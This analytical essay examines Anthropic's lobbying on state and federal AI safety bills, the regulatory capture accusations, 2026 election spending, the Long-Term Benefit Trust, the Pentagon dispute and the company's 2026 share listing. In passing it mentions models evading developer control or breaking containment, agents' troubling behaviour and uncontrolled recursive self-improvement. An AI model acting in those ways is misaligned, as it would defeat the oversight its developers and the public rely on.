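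The first of these bills was California's SB 1047, a failed 2024 proposal on the safety of frontier models. Anthropic suggested changes, and legislators made some of them. On 21 August 2024 Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the new version was "substantially improved" and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs". He added that Anthropic was not certain of this and that parts of the bill still seemed concerning or ambiguous, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024).

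Anthropic was much warmer about the bill's 2025 successor, SB 53. It would require large developers to publish their safety policies and risk analyses, report safety incidents within 15 days, share internal assessments with the state in confidence and protect whistleblowers, or risk fines. Anthropic preferred a federal law but said that advances in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*. The company publicly urged California to pass the bill. No other major AI company openly did so, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei backs President Trump on AI policy*.

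That August, by contrast, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom urging him not to pass regulations that might drive AI start-ups out of the state. *Anthropic Backs California's AI Safety Bill SB 53* reports that the letter didn't mention SB 53 by name. A company can discourage a bill this way without having to explain what is wrong with it.

New York's RAISE Act is the most mixed case. After both chambers of the state legislature had passed it, Anthropic complained that some key definitions were so broad or unclear that companies would struggle to know how to comply. By 2026, WIRED was describing Anthropic as a supporter of the new transparency requirements in California and New York, which much of Silicon Valley had fought. Anthropic was by then asking states for tougher laws, and its head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, said that transparency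 and self-reporting were "no longer sufficient" for the most powerful systems.

This record bears on an accusation by the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2024 benchmark paper. As Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports it, the center alleges that Anthropic sought to weaken proposed legislation in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight. (*The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the center signed in November 2026, similarly accuses the company of lobbying for "self-serving regulation".)

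The charge has some basis. Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047 before giving it qualified support, and objected to RAISE when objections might have helped stop it. But it campaigned for SB 53 when its main competitors didn't. Whether its requests weakened the other two bills depends on the specific changes. A clearer definition can make a law easier to enforce and to obey, while a narrower one may let a company escape it. The same amendment can honestly be described as weakening a bill or improving it, and Anthropic and its critics each chose the description that suited them.

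### The regulatory capture argument

Regulatory capture is the shaping of rules by the regulated industry so that they serve the industry more than the public. Applied to companies with safety missions, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The companies warn that AI is dangerous, and lawmakers come to want rules.
2. Lawmakers don't understand the technology well enough to write the rules, so they ask people who do, many of whom work for the companies.
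3. The companies recommend rules they already follow or can easily afford.
4. The rules burden smaller rivals more heavily, and the big companies gain market share.
5. The big companies can then point to their compliance as proof that they are safe.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that regulatory capture is especially likely where technology changes quickly, companies know far more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. All of this is true of frontier AI. An official who consults only company engineers may come to share their view of what is practical, even if nobody is corrupt.

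The burden on small rivals comes from fixed costs. Suppose testing, audits and lawyers cost any developer $20 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2% of it on compliance, and one with $100 million would spend 20%. The large company might support the law solely because it puts smaller rivals at a disadvantage, even if the law also made AI safer.

But a law can avoid this. SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue under $500 million, so the smaller developer in the example would pay nothing. The industry's history also gives some reason for doubt. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes centralised regulation, but it finds that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for rules that shut out competitors and have more often used existing rules to their advantage.

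Regulatory capture can also occur without new rules. One definition that *Law Proofing the Future* cites covers special interests' influence on state intervention "in any of its forms", which would include persuading a government not to intervene. A company that blocks a safety bill can be accused of capture as fairly as one that writes it. People who apply the term to only one of the two usually base that choice on which laws they dislike.

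### Sacks's accusation and Amodei's reply

The best-known accusation of regulatory capture came from the White House. In October 2025 Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, published a talk in which he called AI "a real and mysterious creature" and urged companies to be open about what they were building. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* reports that he also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. Clark called the accusation perplexing.

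*A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025) gave the company's answer on 21 October. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had supported the $500 million exemption in SB 53 to protect start-ups, and had proposed an early version of it. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense, because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. He said the company had always preferred a single federal standard to a patchwork of state laws. It had opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1, because the ban offered no federal alternative.

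Amodei's argument about start-ups is stronger than Sacks's. His point that they are customers doesn't fully settle the matter, because a start-up that builds on Claude is a customer, but one that trains its own model may become a rival. However, the exemption covers both until they grow large. Sacks's other claim, that Anthropic was seeking an advantage, is harder to dismiss. SB 53 required safety policies like the one Anthropic had already published, so the law demanded less new work from Anthropic than from a large competitor that had never written one. This is consistent with regulatory capture, but also with a company adopting a precaution because it believed in it and then wanting everyone else to do the same.

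404 Media was unimpressed by both sides. It thought many critics of the industry would agree that frightening talk makes AI companies seem more powerful and valuable. It also noted that Sacks and Elon Musk had a more direct way to influence the rules, since they worked for the president.

### Money in the 2026 elections

Sacks's theory implies that big AI companies should welcome safety laws. In the 2026 congressional elections, people from two of the biggest paid for opposite campaigns. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees that wants light federal regulation, had money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and investors such as Marc Andreessen. Public First, which wants stricter rules, was set up to oppose it. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit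 on condition that it did not spend the money on elections. (A condition like this has limited force, because a grant for other work can free up money from other donors.)

Public First says it spent more than $63 million, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. They fought hardest over the New York congressional primary of Alex Bores, who had written the state's RAISE Act. Bores lost the primary, in which Public First spent $15 million to support him and Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him.

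After the victory, OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman, who had already given $25 million, withdrew a planned gift of the same size. This is one of the clearer cases of employees of a company with a safety mission constraining one of its leaders, although Brockman was spending his own money, not the company's. Meta also got back $25 million of the $65 million it had put into the elections, according to a report quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

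Leading the Future backed 48 candidates, of whom 41 won, and Public First backed 17, of whom 10 won. These results are a poor measure of influence, because Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats. Two-thirds of voters said in an exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good, so the side that wanted regulation also had help from public opinion.

The spending weakens the simplest version of the capture argument, because Brockman and OpenAI's investors would have had little reason to fund a campaign against safety laws if those laws reliably protected the largest companies. It doesn't settle the narrower suspicion that such laws favour Anthropic in particular. Anthropic also lobbies on issues other than safety. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) reports that the company spent more on lobbying Congress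 in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and at least $90,000 in a year promoting data-centre development in California.

### The calls to slow down

On 9 September 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents that summer, OpenAI also said that it wanted mandatory national safety requirements. Lawmakers were already paying attention, because an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had just quit and accused both companies of racing ahead irresponsibly.

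The same day, California enacted a law that sets rules for how independent auditors evaluate AI products. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) reports that Lehane announced OpenAI's support at around the time the governor's office announced the signing. The endorsement may have been sincere, but it came too late to affect whether the bill passed.

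On 12 September Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). The essay fits Anthropic's earlier argument that a company can't usefully pause alone.

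Three years after the 2023 commitments, the companies made another voluntary agreement with the White House. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with Trump that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reported that Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. An outside auditor with real access would still be better than no checks at all.

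In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, an Associated Press story, several experts considered what the companies stood to gain from sounding the alarm. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data firm PitchBook, thought they wanted to please investors before their stock-market listings and politicians before the midterms. He expected the leading companies to build a wall around themselves, "using the safety as the reason". Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said talk of extinction distracted from present dangers such as military AI, which already kills people.

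Conrad Stosz, a former head of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complained that the companies were proposing to set the terms of their own audits and choose the auditors, rather than asking for more oversight from the agency that already tests some of their models. Stosz now works for an evaluation company, so he has an interest in the outcome. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, feared that the companies' statements would "dissipate and redirect" the public's will to act.

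Anthropic answered that it had been calling for regulation for several years. This is a fair reply to the suggestion that it took up the subject just before its listing, but it doesn't address who should choose the auditors. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed out that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models, and said that safety "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". This answers doubts about the company's sincerity better than it answers Stosz, who was asking for someone other than the company to be in charge.

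### Anthropic's draft federal bill

In October Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had shared privately with a few congressional offices. The draft allows an unusually direct comparison between what a company says in public and the legislation it wants.

| Subject | Anthropic's public position | The draft |
|---|---|---|
| State laws | "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate" (June 2026) | Would override state rules on risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reports |
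| Stopping a dangerous model | The government should be able to "block or deter dangerous deployments" | The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge, and no other agency could stop a model |
| How much danger | The company calls for action against catastrophic risks | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people |
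| Outside evaluators | Developers should submit to independent evaluation | Registered evaluators, whom the developer could pay if the fee didn't depend on the result |

CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

Charlie Bullock, the LawAI lawyer, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had offered. But he thought its emergency powers were weaker than those in the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before the House, and that it gave the government less room to write further rules. The blogger thezvi, who quotes Bullock's comparison in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, doubted that the draft was better than no law, given the state laws it would displace.

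Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, publicly defended it. He said that some members of Congress had deep reservations about passing a bill that did not constrain state or federal regulation, and that Anthropic had to address the full range of concerns about overriding state law. He said the company would rewrite that part to make clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's capacity to shut down a model. He added that the threshold came directly from California law but probably needed another look.

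SB 53 mainly requires disclosure, however, and a high threshold matters more when it determines whether the government can stop a model. Critics pointed out that the attack on Hugging Face caused far less than $1 billion in damage. This objection is a little hasty, because the draft's test is what harm a model might do, and a judge could treat a small break-in as a warning of a larger one. According to Cimino, companies would also have to report any case in which a model broke containment and got into outside systems. Still, the Commerce Department would have to show that a disaster was imminent, which may not be possible with a new technology until the disaster has begun.

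Anthropic had a reason to want a judge involved. The Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February, and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Bullock suggested that even someone who took safety seriously might limit the shutdown power if they expected a president to use it against a company he disliked. Requiring a court order would protect the public from arbitrary government and Anthropic from the Trump administration, and Anthropic's lobbyists could have written the clause with either purpose in mind.

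### Separating sincerity from self-interest

Most of the safety laws a company supports are ones it would support whether it was sincere or selfish. SB 53 is an example, because it plausibly makes AI safer and places little burden on Anthropic. Laws that set safety against the company's interests are more informative. Supporting a law that would improve safety but hurt the company more than its rivals is evidence of sincerity, while supporting one that would help the company at the expense of safety is evidence against it.

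The federal draft shows signs of both concern for safety and convenience. It would let a court halt a company's internal use of a dangerous model, as well as its release. Mint reports that Claude accounted for more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September, so such an order could stop much of the company's work. thezvi, who disliked the draft, called this power a big improvement on earlier proposals. But the draft would also have replaced state audit rules with a system in which the developer pays its evaluator, and convenience explains that better than concern for safety does.

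Timing helps too, because a company that backs a bill while it might still fail takes a risk that a company praising it after the governor has signed it does not. It also matters whether a company keeps its position when its interests change. Anthropic supported regulation years before its listing, which suggests that Rolfes's explanation is incomplete. OpenAI warned California about driving away start-ups, then asked for national requirements within about a year. It may have learned from its agents' behaviour that summer, or it may have expected laws to come anyway and wanted to help write them.

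Kristy Loke, who researches AI governance at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that the timing of the calls to slow down was "very suspicious", because cheaper Chinese models, which anyone can download and run, were undercutting American ones. But a slowdown that applied only to American companies would make this problem worse by giving Chinese developers time to catch up. It would help the American companies commercially only if it came with restrictions on Chinese models or on the chips needed to train them. So outsiders could get some evidence of the companies' motives by watching whether they would accept limits on themselves without limits on their competitors.

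Loke thought that the companies had both safety concerns and "commercial anxiety". Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, agreed that many of their views were "very genuinely held" but warned against letting the companies form a "safety cartel". In an exchange with a critic, Nathan Calvin, described in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei listed costly decisions such as delaying a model, refusing to sell to Chinese companies and giving 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund. He said that anyone could suggest an ulterior motive for each. He is right, but it is equally a problem if an outsider can always find a good motive.

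Legislators have less need to settle what a company's motives are, because they can change the text of a bill. An evaluator that a developer chooses and pays will want the developer's business again, however sincere the developer is. Cimino said Anthropic was still thinking about how to prevent "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for whichever evaluator is easiest to satisfy. Congress could prevent most of it by having the Commerce Department assign the evaluators, with the companies still paying for them.

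## Anthropic: the reputation for safety, the Pentagon dispute and the 2026 listing

People who buy a company's shares, work for it or rely on its warnings have a harder judgement to make than legislators, who can improve a bill without deciding what the company's motives are. Anthropic has asked for their trust more than most companies have. In 2026 it refused the Pentagon's terms, lost a researcher who accused it of gambling with people's lives, and then sold shares in the largest public offering on record.

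### The founders' bet

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that one of them, Dario Amodei, had written most of OpenAI's Charter. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* gave research reasons for building frontier models, but the company also argues more simply that somebody will reach the frontier anyway, so careful developers should be there. Anthropic has called this "a calculated bet". A Hacker News commenter, kouteiheika, quoted that passage with scorn and asked sarcastically what could be safer than helping the Pentagon kill people.

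Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as OpenAI's business now is. Its stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that the company's directors must consider that purpose, shareholders' financial interests and the other people affected by the company's conduct. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrates the difference with Twitter. When Elon Musk offered far more than the company seemed to be worth, its directors had a duty to sell, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other considerations.

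The legal form gives directors room to put the mission first, but they also decide what counts as public benefit. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press story on Boston 25 News, quotes experts who think this gives the company very wide leeway. In October 2026 Anthropic published a Public Benefit Report with five goals, the first being "The technical problems of AI safety are solved". Davis, in *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved*, found the section on that goal sobering. In that section Anthropic acknowledges, for example, that safeguards against attackers also block some legitimate researchers, who can wait days or weeks for the company to verify them. Anthropic is being fairly open by publishing such problems, but it also chose the goals and wrote the report on its own progress.

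### Who can overrule whom

Anthropic presents the Long-Term Benefit Trust as the main check on its directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* described it as an independent body of five people with no financial stake in the company, who would choose a growing share of the board and eventually a majority. The company's outside lawyers, who helped design the trust, explained it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

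For years outsiders could not verify much of this. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* criticized Anthropic for not publishing the details, and said that its stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust. Fortune (2026) also reported that a supermajority of investors could end it. Outsiders could not tell whether two or three big investors would be enough, because they did not know the size of that supermajority.

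The prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential investors, finally showed how the seven board seats work.

| Board seats | Who fills them |
|---|---|
| Three | The trust alone |
| Three | Shareholders, with the founders casting 50.1% of the votes |
| One | The trust nominates someone, and the board's nominating committee has to agree |

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, writes that the trust can appoint and remove four directors. It can do so only if the nominating committee cooperates, and the Associated Press expected the founders to control that committee.

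If the trustees decided that Dario Amodei was about to release a dangerous model and should go, they would need four votes on the board, because they can't dismiss him themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They can replace their own three directors until all three agree. The fourth vote must come from a director whom the founders' committee accepted and whom the trustees can't remove without that committee's consent. This also assumes that nobody changes the rules first. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (an S-1 is the US filing that contains the prospectus), the founders can overrule the trust if the employees vote with them. Employees hold a special class of shares for such votes, mostly in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity.

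Anthropic's nominating committee limits the trust's formal control of the board. But because the trust can choose most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under the stock exchange's rules and doesn't need to make that committee independent. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic used this exemption to give a committee seat to its president, Daniela Amodei, who is a founder and Dario's sister.

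There is a reasonable case for leaving the founders in charge. They hold 50.1% of the ordinary votes through a company called Founder LLC, however many shares the public buys, so impatient investors cannot outvote them. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes the filing's description of them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". This arrangement is strong protection if the main threat to safety comes from shareholders. The trust is fairly weak protection against the founders' own misjudgement until enough of them have left, when their special share lapses and the trustees gain more control. In Weber's terms, Anthropic has written the rules that will replace its charismatic leaders but delayed the replacement, and on the company's own forecasts the most dangerous models may arrive before it happens.

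Not everyone thinks the trust should be stronger. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard University studied what they call self-appointed mission guardians, people who can override investors for the sake of a mission. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, EIN Presswire's summary of their research, reports their warning that such guardians may do too much as well as too little. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it let independent directors protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, because they thought selling there conflicted with the mission. Unilever lost billions in market value during the dispute that followed, and in 2022 it gave the licensee what it needed to sell the ice cream there permanently, the outcome the directors had opposed.

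Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's board did something similar when it dismissed Altman, and that the risk could explain why Anthropic gave a supermajority of investors the power to remove its guardians. They found only three firms with such guardians, too few to show how often the arrangement fails. Both failures they describe came from sudden public confrontations, so they are weak evidence of what trustees might achieve by choosing careful directors over several years.

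Anthropic has had to reassure investors as well as people worried about safety. In the days after Altman's dismissal, its investors and customers asked Brian Israel, then its general counsel, whether the same thing could happen there. He told them all that it could not, which was probably accurate given how the trust works. The company was therefore presenting the trust both as a check on commercial pressure and as no threat to anyone's investment, and both descriptions are true only as long as the trustees never need to do anything drastic.

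The prospectus is least clear about the most important decision, whether to release a powerful but dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had seen no explicit requirement that management defer to the board on it. OpenAI has a more explicit written safeguard. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Altman still makes the ordinary decisions, and many of the directors who oversee the mission also sit on the commercial board. Even so, a reader who knew only the companies' reputations would probably have expected Anthropic to have the stronger written veto.

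### Two refusals and their price

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best evidence that its leaders will make sacrifices for a principle. By early 2026 the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to let it use their models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in armageddonprose's *Anthropic ‘Head of the Safeguards Research Team’ Resigns*. These limits were narrow, and Anthropic was not refusing to work with the armed forces. Amodei stressed that the company had "never raised objections to particular military operations".

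According to AI Productivity, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk and ordering a six-month phase-out of its products. *A Safe Harbour for Responsible AI* (2026), a manifesto that urged Europe to offer Anthropic a new home, says the president also told every federal agency on 27 February to stop doing business with it. The manifesto quotes Anthropic's reply that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position. Anthropic took the dispute to court. The case was still unresolved on 18 November, the day before the listing, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026).

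Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026 was about $35 billion, so losing a deal reportedly worth up to $200 million would have cost it at most about 0.6% of a year's sales. The supply-chain label was a bigger threat, because a business that sells to the Pentagon might drop Claude rather than risk its own contracts. Anthropic may not have expected this punishment when it first refused, but it kept refusing after it knew, which is better evidence that its commitment to safety is sincere than the original decision was.

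Anthropic's rivals also offer a useful comparison, because OpenAI and Google faced much the same choice and signed. Google had more to fear from the government, so a difference in commitment isn't the only possible explanation. Still, the episode comes closer to a proper test of a costly signal than almost anything else a frontier developer has done, because several companies had to answer the same question within about two months.

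The refusal shows that Anthropic will resist a government over how customers use its models, but not that it will hold back a model that rivals are about to match. Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which ended the general pledge to pause, took effect on 24 February, three days before the government's ban. In the same week, Anthropic kept its limit on surveillance under great pressure and gave up the pledge because it expected competitors to ignore such a limit.

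Amodei later listed the clash among decisions in which Anthropic had sacrificed something. The blogger thezvi, writing about that exchange, agrees that these decisions involved large sacrifices and doubts that any was a scheme, but thinks other legitimate considerations left the company little choice in several cases. Critics who care mostly about present harms are harder to impress, and those who object to military AI as such would see little sacrifice in refusing two uses and offering the rest.

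### What a reputation for safety brings in

The same reputation can attract customers, staff and investors, who want different things from it. Amodei has said openly that it helps with customers. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (December 2025) summarised his view that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, so safety work and commercial success go together. This is plausible, since a bank doesn't want a chatbot that invents account balances. But the stronger this argument is, the less the safety work shows about Anthropic's commitment to safety, because a company that cared only about profit would also have reason to do it.

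The Pentagon dispute is a better test of whether people reward a principle, and some indirect evidence suggests that they do. When OpenAI signed its own deal, customers boycotted ChatGPT. Some presumably moved to Claude, although people also change chatbots because a newer one writes better code. Anthropic's sales rose about 45% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third. thezvi still considered this a rough patch, partly because of unpopular models and strong competition. Customers' opinions of the models seem to have affected the business at least as much as their opinions of the company.

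The evidence about recruits consists of individual cases. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic within weeks. awestover, in *A mistake too critical of Anthropic specifically*, advises engineers who would work on making AI more capable anyway to do it at Anthropic, partly because of its "expensive signalling" about safety. Samin, in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, argues that Anthropic's reputation for safety misleads recruits. He accuses the company of using talk of catastrophic risk to attract people who worry about it, much as OpenAI used its nonprofit status, while its lobbyists sound like any other company's in private meetings with officials. Few outsiders can check what people say in such meetings, though Samin invites Anthropic's employees to ask the officials.

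Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that Anthropic's public benefit status could make some investors discount the stock. Demand was strong in November, but buyers may have assumed that the company's mission would never limit its profits, so the demand doesn't show that investors came to value the mission.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The most damaging criticism before the listing came from Jacob Coxon, who announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he had quit Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

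In a thread that Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* carried in Turkish translation, Coxon said that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed the danger, whereas people at Anthropic understood it well. He said that those at Anthropic raced anyway because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He did not accuse the company of insincerity, but he said it was arrogant to commit the world to that course from a private company's chat channels. He also said that executives expressed more fear in private than in the press, where they wanted to sound reasonable.

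This is a more serious charge than hypocrisy, because evidence of good character doesn't rebut it. If Coxon is right, Anthropic's leaders mean what they say, and their sincerity is one of the reasons they keep going. He also rejected the accusation, common among critics who focus on present harms, that the warnings are a marketing stunt.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He also said he believed Anthropic was trying its best. It counts in the company's favour that a senior employee could write this and keep his job.

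Sceptics pointed out, correctly, that Coxon had revealed no document or hidden incident. His thread offered an informed forecast of what competition would lead the companies to do, and readers learned mainly that someone with inside experience believed it. *Follow the Power*, a strongly partisan newsletter by amuseonx, reports that when WIRED asked Coxon whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he answered "No, not yet". The newsletter takes up a suggestion by David Sacks, the White House adviser, that advocacy groups had helped spread the posts, and adds that some of these groups received grants from a fund associated with Jaan Tallinn, an early Anthropic investor. It concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing anyone. The theory is also a little strange, since an investor would be paying people to publicise an attack on his own company shortly before it sold shares.

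Others also wanted a slower pace. Fortune (2026) reported that in July more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders, had signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. After Coxon left, an Anthropic spokesperson said the world would benefit if the industry had a lawful, verifiable way to pace releases together, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Amodei's essay on the subject followed a few days later. The company and its critic therefore agreed about the danger and broadly about the remedy, but differed over what Anthropic should do while it waited for the rest of the industry.

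### The listing of 19 November

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, raising a record $81.3 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. The shares opened at $111.50, 34% higher, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The price fell back during the day, leaving a market value of $1.75 trillion, and the shares closed at $88.91 on the second day. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion after costs because it also sold shares privately at the same time. Google paid about $10 billion, and Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, paid about $1 billion.

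On the morning of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace its work on new models, and would spend "as long as is necessary" on making sure of their safety before training or releasing them. He added that the company would not bend to business or political pressure. Given what the government had done in February, he had some grounds for the second claim.

The first is much broader than anything in Anthropic's safety framework, which contains no promise to delay if a careless competitor has a similar model. It also fits poorly with the filing. As thezvi reads it, Anthropic will admit outside evaluators whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. Amodei may have meant to go further than the filing, or he may have been describing the same policy more warmly. An investor and a worried citizen could both have left the ceremony reassured, but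 with incompatible expectations of what Anthropic will do when a rival is close behind.

Amodei explained the idea to CNBC by comparing AI development to driving. He said progress that used to go at 60 miles an hour could now go at 200, and Anthropic might choose 90 and use the surplus to build models properly. On this analogy, pacing means moving faster than before but slower than possible. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* pairs his remarks with a recent METR report, which found Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That would be 120 on Amodei's scale, though he did not present his figures as measurements.

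A long pause in training would be expensive for Anthropic because it would still be paying for computers it had rented to train models. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by thezvi, reported that Anthropic had agreed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over seven to ten years, mostly under agreements it can't cancel. Spread evenly, that is $45 billion to $64 billion a year, more than its entire revenue for the year to September.

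But Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, and the share sales would raise that to roughly $249 billion if nothing else changed. That would cover those cloud bills for about four to five and a half years, even if the company sold nothing. In practice it would go on selling its existing models, and it could use idle computers to serve customers or do safety research. In 2023 Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and on these figures it has kept that promise. If it declines to slow down in the next few years, it will be choosing to protect its lead, since it could afford to pause.

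### What a prospectus adds

A company can exaggerate in a mission statement with little legal risk, but exaggerating in a share offering is riskier. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue a company over a materially false or misleading claim in its registration statement without proving that it meant to deceive them. Lawyers therefore have a reason to check claims that a marketing department might let through.

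It also gives them a reason to warn about everything. Anthropic's filing has an unusually large 93 pages of risk factors and says that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This warning is weak evidence of sincerity because it protects the company. Investors who were told of a risk will find it harder to complain if it materializes. The tone is still informative. According to thezvi, the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and Anthropic seemed to play down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. Coxon had made a similar complaint about how executives talk to the press.

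In the filing, Anthropic describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. thezvi takes this to be the core of the business plan, and says Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if it can't achieve it. This is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work of making better AI systems, and Anthropic has warned that it could end with systems nobody controls. The company evidently regards it as both a danger and a competitive advantage, which was less clear before the filing.

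The legal protection covers only investors, so someone who owns no shares can't use this law even if a model harms them. Anthropic told investors that its structure could lead to decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", so a shareholder who loses money because the company delays a model has been warned. A shareholder who loses money because it rushed one would have to show that the filing was misleading about the risk, which is difficult after 93 pages of warnings. Amodei's promise at the opening ceremony is even harder to enforce. An investor who sued over it as fraud would generally have to show that he knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and since he promised to take as long as necessary, Anthropic can decide how long that is.

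Google also put its motto, "Don't Be Evil", in its 2004 prospectus, and the motto was never binding. Gadinis expects more from the continuing scrutiny of a listed company. Anthropic now has to publish regular financial reports, and analysts will ask about delays, incidents and spending. He thinks companies answer such questions partly because they want investors to trust them. That should give outsiders more information, but most of the people asking will want to know whether safety is costing too much.

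### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November, the day before the listing, the Center for AI Safety published a statement that ended by calling on people to reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power". At least 80 people signed it. The signatories named in *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the law professors Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe, and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Anthropic's competitor xAI, also signed.

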